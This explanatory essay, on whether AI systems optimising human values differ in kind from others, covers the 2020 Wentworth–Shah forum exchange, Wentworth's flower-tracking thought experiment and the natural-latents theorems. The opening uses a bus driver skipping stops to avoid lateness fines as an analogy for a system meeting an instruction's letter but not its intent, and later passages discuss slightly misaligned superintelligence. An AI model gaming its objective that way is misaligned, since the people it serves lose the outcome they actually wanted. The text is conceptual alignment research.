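# Is there a sharp divide between systems that optimise human values and systems that do not?

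## The claim and the exchange in which it was made

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. A bus company that fines its drivers for lateness wants passengers to arrive on time, but a driver can avoid the fine by skipping stops where passengers are waiting. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap between an instruction and the wish behind it in machines that may become far more capable than the people instructing them. They disagree about whether systems that optimise human values differ in kind from all others or whether alignment is only a matter of degree. In July 2020 the researcher John Wentworth argued for a sharp divide, using an analogy with pointing at a flower.

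"Human values" here means whatever a person, or people, actually want. The dispute is partly about what determines this. To optimise is to choose actions that bring about outcomes ranked higher by some standard, as a satnav does when it picks the quickest route. A utility function expresses such a standard in numbers, giving better outcomes higher scores. Where outcomes are uncertain, the optimiser multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a commuter who cares only about travel time might choose between a train that always takes 30 minutes and a bus that takes 20 minutes on seven days in ten and 60 on the other three. The bus averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes, so this commuter takes the train. A commuter who also cares about the fare may take the bus, even though the travel times are the same.

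Neither commuter could choose without a world-model, a mind's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, which it uses to predict and plan. Some parts of a world-model can be observed directly, like the bus at the stop. Others are latent variables, quantities that a mind infers but never observes directly. For example, a woman whose friend has cancelled dinner twice and answers the phone in a flat voice infers that the friend is unhappy. Much of what people care about seems to be latent in this way. A parent wants a child to be happy, not just to smile, and a machine that shared this wish would have to aim at something it could not observe directly.

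### The July 2020 exchange

On 14 July 2020 a user called philip_b posted *Classification of AI alignment research* on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers often argue. The post sorted research into theoretical work to clear up confusion about basic concepts, "good enough" alignment of AI short of superintelligence, and alignment of superintelligent AI. It ranked the "good enough" work last. According to philip_b, humanity will eventually create a superintelligent AI unless it goes extinct first, and the AI will then make the important decisions. Such an AI would be an extremely powerful optimiser, so even a slight misalignment would be catastrophic. On this view, engineering and empirical testing might be enough for a human-level system, but a superintelligent one would have to be aligned perfectly.

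Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. He wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. He was then known as one of the more hopeful people working on alignment. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded while he was a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he put the chance that things go well without extra intervention from longtermists (people who prioritise the far future) at about 90%, and called the figure extremely rough.

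He replied to philip_b that all alignment is "good enough" alignment. He wrote that perfect alignment exists only in idealised theory, and that in practice people can only have more or less confidence in the system they are building. He asked what would count as "hacky" and what would not. He accepted the intuition that a slightly misaligned superintelligence is dangerous, but did not find it very strong, because every other human is a little misaligned with him and there are still some he would feel all right about making God. He also doubted that anyone now needs to align a near-omnipotent AI. He thought the job was to align the somewhat-better-than-human AI that will build and align the next one, though he granted that this first system would need "a pretty strong guarantee".

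Wentworth took up the remark about perfection. He was then developing an account of abstraction, and Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, later introduced him as an independent alignment researcher with a plan for understanding agency through "natural abstractions", summaries of parts of the world that many different kinds of mind would find and use. He conceded that nobody can be 100% certain there is no bug in the code, but he saw "a sharp, qualitative distinction" between systems that are optimising for human values and systems that are not. He guessed that the disagreement stemmed from his view that people mean something natural and precise when they point to "human values", much as they do when they point to a flower. Getting from the flower to the values takes several steps, but he expected the notion to remain neither underspecified nor fully subjective. He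 thought that the molecules of a human brain form a physical system which, in a well-defined sense, "wants things", and that what it wants is also well defined.

Wentworth was arguing by analogy, and he hedged accordingly. He expected the precision to carry over from flowers to values, but he did not try to show this in his comment.

Shah replied that he broadly agreed, and that the sharp distinction was one of his reasons for *optimism*. He said that when people on LessWrong attack "good enough" alignment, they are usually attacking methods. They hold that "nothing except proofs" will work, because only proofs give near-100% confidence. He worried that he might be strawmanning them, but philip_b wrote elsewhere, in *Classification of AI alignment research*, that he basically subscribed to that argument for superintelligent agents. Wentworth, by contrast, was talking about the internal structure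 of the AI, and there Shah also expected a sharp divide. But he thought people's ability to get on the right side of it varied smoothly across the methods they might use. In his view, the "engineering approach" had more of a shot at working because aligned and unaligned computation probably do differ in kind, though he said this was not a big factor in his optimism.

He did not explain why a sharp divide should help the engineer, but it may help in the way it does with a door key. A key either turns the lock or fails to, yet locks have some tolerance, so a slightly rough key can still open the door completely. If alignment works the same way, a method with errors could still produce a fully aligned system. The analogy does not show whether AI systems have any such tolerance.

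### Internals, outcomes and methods

Shah's reply separates claims that arguments about "perfect" alignment tend to run together.

- The claim about internals: what a system is aimed at either is human values or is something else, with a difference of kind between the two.
- The claim about outcomes: a powerful system aimed slightly wrong produces results far worse than one aimed right.
- The claim about methods: only near-certain methods, such as proofs, can put a system on the right side of the divide.

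In his remark about a sharp distinction, Wentworth asserts only the claim about internals. The post he was commenting on depends on the claim about outcomes.

A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the rest. Shah comes close to holding only the claim about internals, since he accepted the divide, was lukewarm about the danger of slight misalignment, and thought ordinary methods could succeed.

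A spacecraft bound for Mars illustrates the claim about outcomes alone. Errors of a tenth and two tenths of a degree differ only in size, and either can lose the craft. Controllers prevent this by measuring the drift and correcting it, not by proving a theorem. Someone could see AI the same way, as a matter of degree where small errors can be disastrous but careful engineering can prevent the disaster. One commenter on *Classification of AI alignment research* goes further and argues that the danger doesn't depend on optimisation at all. On this view, nuclear weapons optimise nothing but still need to be very well aligned, because any system that can make big changes quickly does.

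The claim about methods can also be held by itself, though this looks harder because the claim mentions a divide. The divide can be a line that people have drawn for convenience. Suppose an electoral authority requires that counting software misread fewer than one ballot in a billion. Software just above that limit is not different in kind from software just below it, and a single misread ballot is no disaster. But a test on a million ballots cannot show that the software meets the standard, while a proof about the code might. An analogous view of AI would be that misalignment comes in degrees and small amounts are tolerable, but that no amount of testing can show that a system cleverer than its testers is within the tolerance.

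A little arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a given method produces a system aimed at human values, let *R* be the value of the future if it does, and *W* the value if it does not. The expected value of using the method is

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*, which equals *W* + *p* × (*R* − *W*).

The sum has only two terms because of the claim about internals. If alignment came in degrees, the sum would need a term for each degree. The claim about outcomes is that the gap *R* − *W* is enormous even when the system on the wrong side has only just missed. The claim about methods is that *p* stays low until someone has a proof or something near it. Shah thought that *p* climbs gradually as methods improve, so work that raises it from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth a tenth of the gap. On that view, a larger gap makes each unit of progress in ordinary engineering more valuable.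 It also makes a final *p* of 0.9 much less comforting, and this is probably where Shah and the people who want proofs mainly disagree. They can agree about the divide and still disagree about how high *p* has to be and how high it can get without proofs.

### The argument in numbered premises

Wentworth's reasoning, written out in steps, runs as follows.

1. There is a fact about what a human brain wants.
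2. That fact can be referred to precisely.
3. A system's optimisation either is directed at that referent or is not.
4. Therefore the divide between systems that optimise human values and systems that do not is one of kind.

Wentworth stated premises 1 and 2 outright. He left premise 3 unstated, and Shah came nearer to stating it when he asked whether the AI is in fact optimising for human values "or something else". The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, because a precise target does not by itself divide the things aimed at it into two kinds. The North Pole has an exact position, but a walker can still be heading only roughly towards it. Premise 3 also has to mean more than its wording guarantees. Everything either is tall or is not, yet height varies by degree. Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if being directed at human values does not vary in this way.

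Premise 1 concerns one brain. Wentworth said in the thread that he would talk about a single human because disagreement between people was a separate matter. If the argument succeeds, it therefore establishes a divide with respect to one person's values, and extending it to the values of people in general takes a further step. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects to this looseness, since "human" might mean the speaker, any single individual, most humans, or humans as they will be after reflection. It also objects that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what is morally good. These objections bear on premise 2 as well, because a phrase with several candidate meanings does not yet refer precisely to any of them.

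The objections that values are underspecified and that preferences are constructed both target premise 1. According to the first, more than one answer to what a person values remains once all the relevant facts are in. According to the second, people often produce a preference only when asked, so their answer doesn't report anything that was already there. A defender of premise 1 has to say what kind of fact a person's values are. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, grants that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, argues that the ordinary concept of preference is inadequate, and proposes that values are mental representations encoding the brain's value function, roughly its running estimate of how much reward a situation promises. Wentworth himself took a person's values to be what that person's changing picture of them is converging on through reflection,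 which helps premise 1 only if reflection does converge.

Several objections apply to premise 2, that we can refer precisely to what people want, even granting that people want things. A third participant in the 2020 thread replied to Wentworth that human brains make labels whether or not anything in the world corresponds to them, and that the field needs a theory on which things go acceptably *without* a precise notion of human values. This led to a long dispute over whether a log is a tree. Charlie Steiner has objected that there are too many candidate abstractions of human values, a problem that *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* judges less serious than he does. Much of what people care about also consists of latent variables, so it is unclear what in the world a reference to their values would pick out, a difficulty Wentworth later called the pointers problem.

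Evidence from trained AI models bears on premise 3. A system might pursue a mixture of things, different things in different settings, or nothing stable enough to count as a target, and in any of these cases "directed or not" would describe it poorly. The idea of a near miss also challenges premise 3, if a system can be *almost* directed at human values. Even if all the premises hold, near misses could make the conclusion less important, because a difference of kind matters less if some systems on the wrong side would produce a world nearly as good. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* makes the conclusion less important for a different reason. It defines success in a way that does not require AI systems to be "aligned" in the usual sense, so people could solve the problem with machines on the wrong side of Wentworth's line.

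## Pointing at a flower

The flower in Wentworth's comparison comes from *Pointing to a Flower*, where he asked earlier in 2020 how to refer precisely to an everyday object in terms of only the particles that make it up. A solution would support premise 2 of his argument, because at least one ordinary human concept would then refer to something definite.

Wentworth poses a problem about a computer simulation of a garden that models every molecule. At the start, a user may draw a boundary around one flower to pick it out, but the code gets no further help. At any later moment, it should be able to list the particles now in the flower, or render a picture of the flower with the background removed. It must track the same flower as it moves, grows, opens and wilts, even though most of its molecules are replaced and its neighbours look just like it. The code may return an error once the flower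 has rotted away. Wentworth wants it to identify "this flower" roughly as a person would.

Several definitions look promising, and he gives a case that defeats each of them.

| Definition of the flower | Case that defeats it |
| --- | --- |
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | A living flower replaces most of its molecules |
| Whatever occupies the original place | The flower moves |
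| Whatever looks like the thing first outlined | The flower blooms or wilts, or another flower looks the same |
| One instance of a recurring pattern, found by clustering similar things | The garden may have no other flowers |
| The dense region continuous with the starting region | Someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water |
| The contents of cell membranes holding its DNA, plus a few microns around them | A scientist swells the flower to see it better under a microscope, and the cells burst |

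The DNA definition has the further trouble that it cannot tell a plant from its clone and is useless for a chair.

### The boundary with the smallest summary

Wentworth's own answer starts from a general account of abstraction. He divides the variables of the simulation into the ones inside the boundary (*X*), the ones far away (*Y*), and the noisy ones in between (*Z*). Suppose *Y* is a beehive at the far end of the garden and *Z* is the air. The jostling of air molecules wipes out nearly everything about *X* before it can affect the hive. What gets through is a summary, *f*(*X*), which includes the flower's shape and colour. Someone who knows *f*(*X*) learns nothing more about the hive by studying the rest of the flower:

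*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)).

The boundary extends through time as well as space, forming a tube, and many different tubes begin at the user's drawing. Suppose a gardener carries the flower to the other end of a bench. One tube moves with the flower, while another stays where the flower was, so the flower is now outside it and counts as "far away". The cells keep roughly the same arrangement during the move, so their arrangement beforehand gives a lot of information about the flower's arrangement afterwards, when it is far away from the second tube. The summary for that tube therefore has to include the position of every cell. The summary for the first tube can leave these positions out, because that detail stays inside the tube and the air destroys any information that leaks out.

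As an illustration, if the flower's shape and colour take 10,000 bits to describe and its cell arrangement takes 10 million, the tube that follows the flower needs a summary of 10,000 bits and the one left behind needs about 10,010,000. If a tube follows the flower but drops one petal halfway, its summary has a length between these two, because the summary must include that petal's cells. Moving the boundary off the flower makes the summary longer, so Wentworth identifies the "true" flower with a local minimum, a boundary where no small change shortens the summary.

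A boundary that followed every particle that had ever interacted with the flower might need an even smaller summary, because hardly anything would escape it. To rule out such boundaries, Wentworth minimises the information in *f*(*X*) plus the complexity of the boundary.

With that addition, the earlier counterexamples stop being a problem, at least in theory. New molecules take up places in the same arrangement, while a lookalike has a different one. Water wipes out fine detail at least as well as air does. The swollen specimen keeps its structure, as the swelling technique is meant to ensure. A person looking at a flower doesn't need to know how its cells are arranged, only to believe that they have an arrangement and that the veins run today roughly as they did yesterday.

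### Objections and replies

Physicists with the right instruments could map the inside of a flower from three metres away, perhaps with microwaves, so fine detail does seem to leak out. Wentworth replied that a boundary is only a way of sorting variables, so the microwaves can count as "nearby", and that the information they carry turns to noise as soon as they hit something that isn't a detector.

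Commenters on the post asked which things the method would pick out, and what would make the code choose the flower rather than a petal, which is also an object. Wentworth agreed that a boundary around the petal would also be a local minimum, but said that it would not match the user's drawing. The north half of the flower and "this cubic metre of air" are not objects by his test, although people can refer to them. He thought that this counted in favour of the test, because if someone points at a cubic metre of air and asks where it is five minutes later, there is no natural answer. It could be the same region of space, the same molecules, or the region that the wind has carried along. He granted that a culture might have a word for the north half of a flower, say because it catches more sun, and that his approach would then apply to it. In his view the subjective part is the choice of which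 far-away things matter, and objections that abstractions depend on the observer, or that there are too many of them, start from that choice.

He concluded that since random chunks of space are not candidates, the user's drawing only has to be "good enough", and the code can refine it by moving to the nearest local minimum. This bears on the July exchange because an imprecise method hits a precise target, much as Shah hoped ordinary engineering might. But another of Wentworth's replies limits how far this method can be relied on. A commenter suggested "the flower except for cell #13749788206" as an unwanted local minimum, and he accepted it as a well-defined object that a person could track once someone had pointed it out. If so, the code could start from a drawing that carelessly left out one cell and settle on the flower without that cell, though this hardly matters with flowers.

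Another difficulty is that the method relies on uncertainty. Today's cell positions give information about tomorrow's only to someone who doesn't already know both. Wentworth first replied that real observers never know every molecule. This didn't satisfy him, because he thought a superintelligence with extremely precise knowledge of a deterministic garden should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He therefore proposed a causal criterion for deterministic worlds, in which *f*(*X*) must contain whatever one needs to predict the far-away variables after someone intervenes, for example by moving a cell. He expected chaos to make the effects of such tiny interventions look like noise, and called this answer "very hand-wavy".

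One commenter suspected that the method implicitly relied on human intuition. In the commenter's view, brains recognise flowers by clustering recurring patterns and can combine known patterns, which is how a person would recognise a rubber wine glass at first sight. A completely different method should then either give different answers from people quite often or depend on human judgement somewhere. Wentworth answered that both approaches aim to find the same thing, because a mind that notices a recurring pattern infers a hidden structure that causes it, and his method looks for that structure directly. The commenter accepted that recurring patterns and such structures might usually occur together, but listed "emotion", "grammar", "running" and "cold" as words for recurring patterns that have no stable low-level structure behind them. Wentworth said these examples seemed right. This may be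 the most important concession in the thread for his argument about human values, because "wanting" looks a good deal more like "emotion" than like "flower".

Wentworth acknowledged that all of this was a sketch. Simulating a flower molecule by molecule takes far too much computation, so he proposed testing the idea on waves. A wave's particles and shape change as it travels, and there may be similar waves nearby, but simulating it takes little computation. None of the later posts that link to *Pointing to a Flower* has a title suggesting that anyone ran the wave test.

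### From one flower to many minds

Tracking a flower does not show that different minds would pick out the same flower. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns whether they would. In his conversation with Filan, Wentworth divided it into three claims: the physical world contains natural abstractions, these are mostly the abstractions humans use, and they come mostly from information that remains relevant at a distance, as the flower's shape does at the hive.

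He calls his theorem for the third part the telephone theorem. If things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that is passed along almost perfectly. Noise destroys the rest, just as it destroys most of a message whispered down a long line of people. Which information survives can depend on the direction. Filan imagined a house with one antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* and another the heart rates of everyone inside, and Wentworth agreed that observers in different places could get different abstractions of the same house.

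Wentworth had arguments but no theorem for the first two parts. One argument is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a learner with no expectations would have to be told whether practically every one showed an apple. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings, and since they end up agreeing with adults, the lists must be similar. This is decent evidence about humans, who share a type of brain and a way of life, but weaker evidence about other kinds of mind. Wentworth told Filan that his mathematics did not yet address which kinds the hypothesis covers.

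### Natural latents

The later mathematics deals with two minds directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same data but may explain the data with entirely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her concept can be recovered from whatever concepts Bob uses.

Their answer requires splitting the data into at least two parts. A latent variable is *natural* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

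- Mediation: once the latent is known, the parts are independent, so one part says nothing further about another.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

A biased coin shows both conditions at work. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times and splits the record into two halves of 500. A person who doesn't know the bias and sees 306 heads in the first half will expect about as many in the second. The first half has told them something. A person who already knows the bias expects 300 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first, so the bias mediates between the halves. Either half also reveals the bias fairly well. The standard error of an estimate from 500 flips is

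√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

so one half might suggest 0.61 and the other 0.59, and either would rule out a fair coin. With ten flips in each half, the standard error would be about 0.15 and redundancy would fail. Whether a natural latent exists thus depends partly on how one cuts up the data.

Redundancy holds only approximately here, because no number of flips gives the bias exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits of remaining uncertainty. In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, with no idea of its bias beforehand, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The second batch leaves her with an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result in the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair, where either side could come up more often.

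The central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. Similarly, if two offices can communicate only through one courier's bag, and both independently know the date of a merger, the date must have been in the bag. In Carol's case, the coin's bias mediates between the batches, so by the theorem it must determine which side won, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

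If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, because it fully explains the connection between the parts. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, so a translator with access to Bob's model could in principle compute her concept from his, even if Bob knows much more than she does. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

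Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could memorise the first 500 flips instead of forming a concept of bias. This counts as a full explanation of the connection between the halves, because once he knows the first half, it provides no further information about the second. Alice's concept is then recoverable from Bob's memory only if the first half alone determines it. Bob could equally memorise the second half, so each half alone must determine Alice's concept, which is the redundancy condition.

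The flower fits this scheme quite well. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems whose state, after enough time, divides into a part that has almost certainly stayed the same and a part that has been thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. For a flower on Monday and on Thursday, the layout of the veins would belong to the unchanged part and the motion of individual water molecules to the scrambled part.

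### What the theorems assume

The guarantee holds only when Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data, can agree on how to split it, and each have latents that account for everything connecting the parts. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. In the exact case, there must be some quantity that each part determines by itself and that accounts for everything connecting them. The theorems don't prove that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that many will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary sufficient for predicting one part from another, which suits a mind with limited memory.

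The assumption that both agents make identical predictions is hard to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a cable that carries a million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and the other that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2^−50, roughly one in a quadrillion. By the usual information-theoretic measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the natural latent is the whole million-bit message for the first agent and empty for the second. So no general theorem can guarantee that agents who are close by this measure will have similar natural latents.

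How much this matters is debatable. One commenter said that the two agents live in "very epistemically different worlds", and that a person and a machine trained on similar data might not differ in this way. The post also offers a partial fix, a way of constructing the latents that does carry over between nearby predictions, although its error bound worsens as the number of variables grows. Still, the clean version of the theorem requires exact agreement about the world, which people and AI systems never have.

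A second gap took longer to close. The temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person in the room has goose pimples. Temperature may explain the whole connection between the two, but neither the mirror nor the skin reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call this kind of latent "stochastic", and their first theorems, from 2023, were about such latents. A "deterministic" latent is one that each part almost completely determines, such as whether the room is above or below the temperature at which mirrors fog. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) proves that deterministic latents are approximately unique, apart from relabelling, so they give a much cleaner guarantee than stochastic ones.

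In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too (∃ means "there exists"). Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then showed that one step was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* repaired that step in October 2025 by measuring error differently, and a new proof of the full result followed in August 2026. The translation theorems never depended on this result, but it affects how many real cases they cover, because stochastic latents are easier to find in practice.

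### What carries over to wants

For objects, the construction makes a good case that a concept can refer to something definite even though no particular set of molecules, fixed place or constant appearance defines it. It also explains how a rough gesture can be enough to pick out an object. Wentworth told Filan that this should help with values too, because people care about things like trees and windows and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. Someone trying to learn what a person values could then ignore nearly all the goals conceivable at the level of physics. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* likewise presents natural latents as a way to connect a neural network's internal model with a human's.

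Wentworth's code starts from a boundary that somebody drew around a flower, but it is hard to see where anyone would draw one around what a woman wants. Given a boundary around her brain, the code could follow the brain through years of molecular turnover. That would identify the organ that does the wanting but not what she wants, which may be for her son to be happy in another city.

Natural latents suggest a better test. Suppose we record a man's choices at work in spring and at home in autumn. If one set of priorities explained everything the two records had in common, and either record alone were enough to reveal those priorities, they would be a natural latent over his choices. Two observers who made the same predictions about him, and whose models explained what the records had in common, could then translate his priorities between their models. The theorems would apply to him as they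 do to the coin, but they give no reason to think he has such priorities. If his choices in autumn depend mostly on how someone worded the question, redundancy fails and there may be nothing for the observers to translate.

Even a perfect translation would concern only what a mind can represent, while Premise 3 is about what a system is aimed at. A burglar may know exactly which possessions a family would most hate to lose, and may know it in the same terms as they do. A guard may know the same thing but aim to protect those possessions, so a theorem about shared concepts cannot establish what a system is aimed at.

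## Whether a concept can be precise when its edges are blurred

The code in Wentworth's garden has to follow one flower that somebody has already outlined, but "human values" is a general term, more like "tree", and nobody has outlined what it covers. The objector in the July 2020 thread held that brains make labels whether or not anything corresponds to them. European doctors, for example, spent centuries treating patients for an excess of black bile, a fluid that does not exist. The objector had once assumed that "human values" points at some thing, but had come to see this as the mistake of essentialism, the belief that because we have the word "roundness", there must be a roundness-essence somewhere in the world.

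Wentworth answered by imagining a group of people who split off from everyone else so long ago that they share no culture with us and had to invent their own language. If they live among trees, he thought, they clearly have a word that means roughly what "tree" does. He also suggested putting two people in separate but identical rooms and asking each to point to whatever a word names. If they keep pointing to the same thing, he argued, the word corresponds to a pattern in the world. He granted that "human values" is too abstract for this exact test, but thought there was more than enough similar evidence.

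The test may establish less than he needs. Two doctors of the old school might both have pointed to the same gloomy patient and noticed something real, such as low mood, while badly misdescribing it. Agreement about "human values" could likewise show that the term refers to something real without showing that it resembles what people think they mean.

### Acorns, logs and clusters

The objector then asked whether an acorn is a tree, and asked the same about a seedling, an acorn that has sprouted in a plastic bag, a dead tree lying on the ground, a log, and a log without its bark. Some culture probably disagrees with Wentworth about at least two of these, and he might disagree with himself in another context. The objector accepted that trees exist, and that a clever program sorting things by similarity would find a group more or less like "tree", but said that a program looking for the one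 true definition would soon run into problems. And a program that made its own groups, then learned from a few examples which of them people call "tree", would be the kind of "good enough" hack that was in dispute at the start of the thread.

"Wrong questions", Wentworth replied. A cluster is a group of similar items in some data, and it can have an exact definition even if nobody can say whether certain items belong to it. His example was a cluster that follows a bell curve with mean 3.55 and variance 2.08. To see how this works, add a second cluster of the same size and spread, centred on 8. An item at 5.775 lies halfway between the two centres and is equally likely to come from either. An item at 5 comes from the first cluster with a probability of about 84%. Someone who assigns every item to the nearer centre will get about 6% of them wrong, and no amount of extra data will reduce this.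 Yet 10,000 samples from the first cluster give its mean with a standard error of only

√(2.08 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014,

and a million samples give it to within about 0.0014. The uncertainty about the item at 5.775 is permanent, while the uncertainty about the cluster can shrink as far as anyone likes.

Wentworth thought that "tree" works in this way. The word refers to a model of what produces our observations of trees, and a log is a borderline case, like an item near 5.775. He said the same of one person's values. In his view, "what does she want?" doesn't always have a definite answer, and shouldn't, because values themselves can be indefinite. A woman torn between two job offers may have no preference. If there is a pattern to her values, an AI that pointed at it, ambiguities included, would be perfectly aligned with her.

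This seems a good answer to the acorns and logs, and philosophers of science have given a similar one. Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds, such as biological species, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Interbreeding, for example, helps to keep the members of a species alike. No single property is essential, and Boyd expected borderline cases, so a definition that ruled them out would misdescribe the kind. He also applied the account to moral goodness, which he took to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another. Boyd's mechanism gives us a reason to expect the next member of the cluster to resemble the others, which a bell curve does not. A defender of premise 2 would want to know what mechanism does this for one person's values.

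### One concept or two

The objector still disagreed, arguing that Wentworth was assuming that someone who calls logs trees in one context but not in another has a single concept with a blurred edge. The person might equally have two related concepts and use context to choose between them, as English speakers do with "bank".

Wentworth thought that prediction could settle whether a word names one concept or several. Someone who studies logs also learns about saplings, for instance how wood grows. A mind with separate notions of "tree" for saplings and for logs would miss this, so it would predict less well. If it applied what it learned about logs to saplings anyway, it wouldn't really be treating "tree" as a word with two meanings. By the same standard, "values" names one concept only to the extent that learning, for example, what people will pay for helps to predict what they will regret.

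Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) had already given a precise version of this idea. It considers six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed the same five black bars in each picture but added different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only 1% of the dots are wrong, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the nine exceptions. Each exception takes ten bits, enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits and the rule for the bars a few more. With 25% noise, the best code still needs about 730 bits plus the rule, which is less than 900. With 50% noise, there is no saving, and the picture looks random. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

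By this criterion the bars are real even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, much as trees are real despite the logs. Dennett wanted to say the same about beliefs and other mental states, which people attribute to each other mainly because doing so predicts behaviour so well. But his criterion counts a great many patterns as real, and he remarks that creatures with other senses or interests might readily notice patterns invisible to us. Whether two pictures of the bars with 25% noise in different places have the same pattern also depends on the purpose. Someone has to list the exceptions only if they need exact copies rather than just the bars.

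### Choosing what to measure

Another commenter in the 2020 thread made a related objection to the cluster example. Before anyone can find a cluster, they have to decide what counts as an item, which features to measure, and how to measure them. The bell curve is itself a simplifying assumption. The commenter agreed that a concept can be well defined without sorting everything perfectly, but concluded that no concept is *perfectly* defined.

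The average of two squares depends on whether we average their sides or their areas. If one square has sides of 1 and the other has sides of 3, averaging the sides gives a square with sides of 2 and an area of 4, while averaging the areas gives 5. Both figures are exact. The choice of features matters more with trees. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to an oak, so a botanist who sorts plants by ancestry will find no group that matches "tree", while a forester who sorts them by height and wood will find one easily.

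This doesn't make categories arbitrary. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* distinguishes a political map that shows no mountains from a geographical map that omits Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there. People's purposes can determine which features go on a map, but its accuracy depends on the landscape. In one special case, the facts even determine which pattern is best. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reports a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield that the optimal pattern for prediction is unique, apart from some cases of probability zero. But that result applies once somebody has chosen what to observe and what to predict, and it concerns the best possible prediction, whereas most human concepts are rougher and take less effort to use.

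Wentworth replied to the commenter that an AI should point at the pattern in the world, not at a person's simplified model of it. If the model fits several patterns, the right one is whichever the person's model moves towards as they learn more. This is plausible for trees, since anyone can look at more trees, but it works for values only if reflection on them converges.

The original objector had a more practical worry, that programs learning from a few human examples will give different answers depending on how they rank the patterns that fit. A program could choose the simplest pattern, but which one is simplest depends on the programming language, and the program also needs a setting for how abstract human concepts tend to be. Wentworth expected a fairly large class of programs to converge over time, because they all learn from the same universe. He agreed that an arbitrary design would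 not converge on the meaning of "human values" with a realistic amount of data, and he hoped that his work on abstraction would help in choosing a better one.

### Too many good concepts

Even if every cluster is as precise as Wentworth says, it may be unclear which of them "human values" refers to. The hope behind natural abstractions is that a person and an AI will have almost the same concept of human values, so that people need only get the AI to use it as a target. In *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Steiner (2022) worries that too many such concepts are natural. People have several ways of talking about one another, with different basic terms, and more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". An economist might describe a man's values by what he gives up to get other things, and a biographer by what he was proud and ashamed of. If one of these concepts is natural,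 the others probably are too, and they may even form a continuum.

Steiner concludes that the structure of the world provides most of the information needed to pick out a target, but not almost all of it. The rest is harder to supply than it may sound. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough in principle to pick one concept out of a thousand, but neighbouring concepts give the same answers about ordinary cases. Nearly any notion of what a father values will include his daughter's safety, so asking about it eliminates almost nothing. The informative questions concern unusual cases, such as whether he would want her to be happy through a drug that made her forget him, and these are the questions to which he is least likely to have a clear answer. Blurred edges therefore matter when choosing between clusters that differ mainly at their edges, even though they did no harm when the task was to locate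 a single cluster.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, which its author DragonGod described as unconfident, replied that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if efficient learning programs favour it more strongly and if it is easier to locate inside efficient models of the universe. AI systems should then tend to use the most natural concept in each group of similar ones, leaving fewer competing concepts. DragonGod defined "ideal values" as those that fully informed people would be happy for powerful systems to optimise, but guessed that the most natural concept would instead be a minimal model of what the various versions have in common.

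A commenter asked how this helped if the concept an AI would learn was not the one people wanted it to optimise. DragonGod thought that optimising the minimal model would be "existentially safe", but gave no argument for this, and it is not obvious. The economist and the biographer may both find that a man loves his daughter, while only the biographer notices how much he minds being watched. A model restricted to what they agree on would leave out his privacy. More generally, DragonGod's ranking measures how easily programs learn a concept, and there is no evident reason why the easiest concept to learn should be the one people would most want a machine to act on.

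### Whether other minds would share the concept

The ranking also assumes that different minds would agree on it. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share concepts, this is almost entirely because the minds are alike. A program can form the concept "blue" with a colour camera but not with a black-and-white one. Goals also affect which concepts a program forms. In the post's example, two programs play a game on a six-by-six grid, where they can turn squares black or white. Both see the whole grid but have too little memory to treat each square separately. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a black four-by-four block with a white border.

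The first program would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim, because 8 of the 18 squares in each half belong to the middle block.

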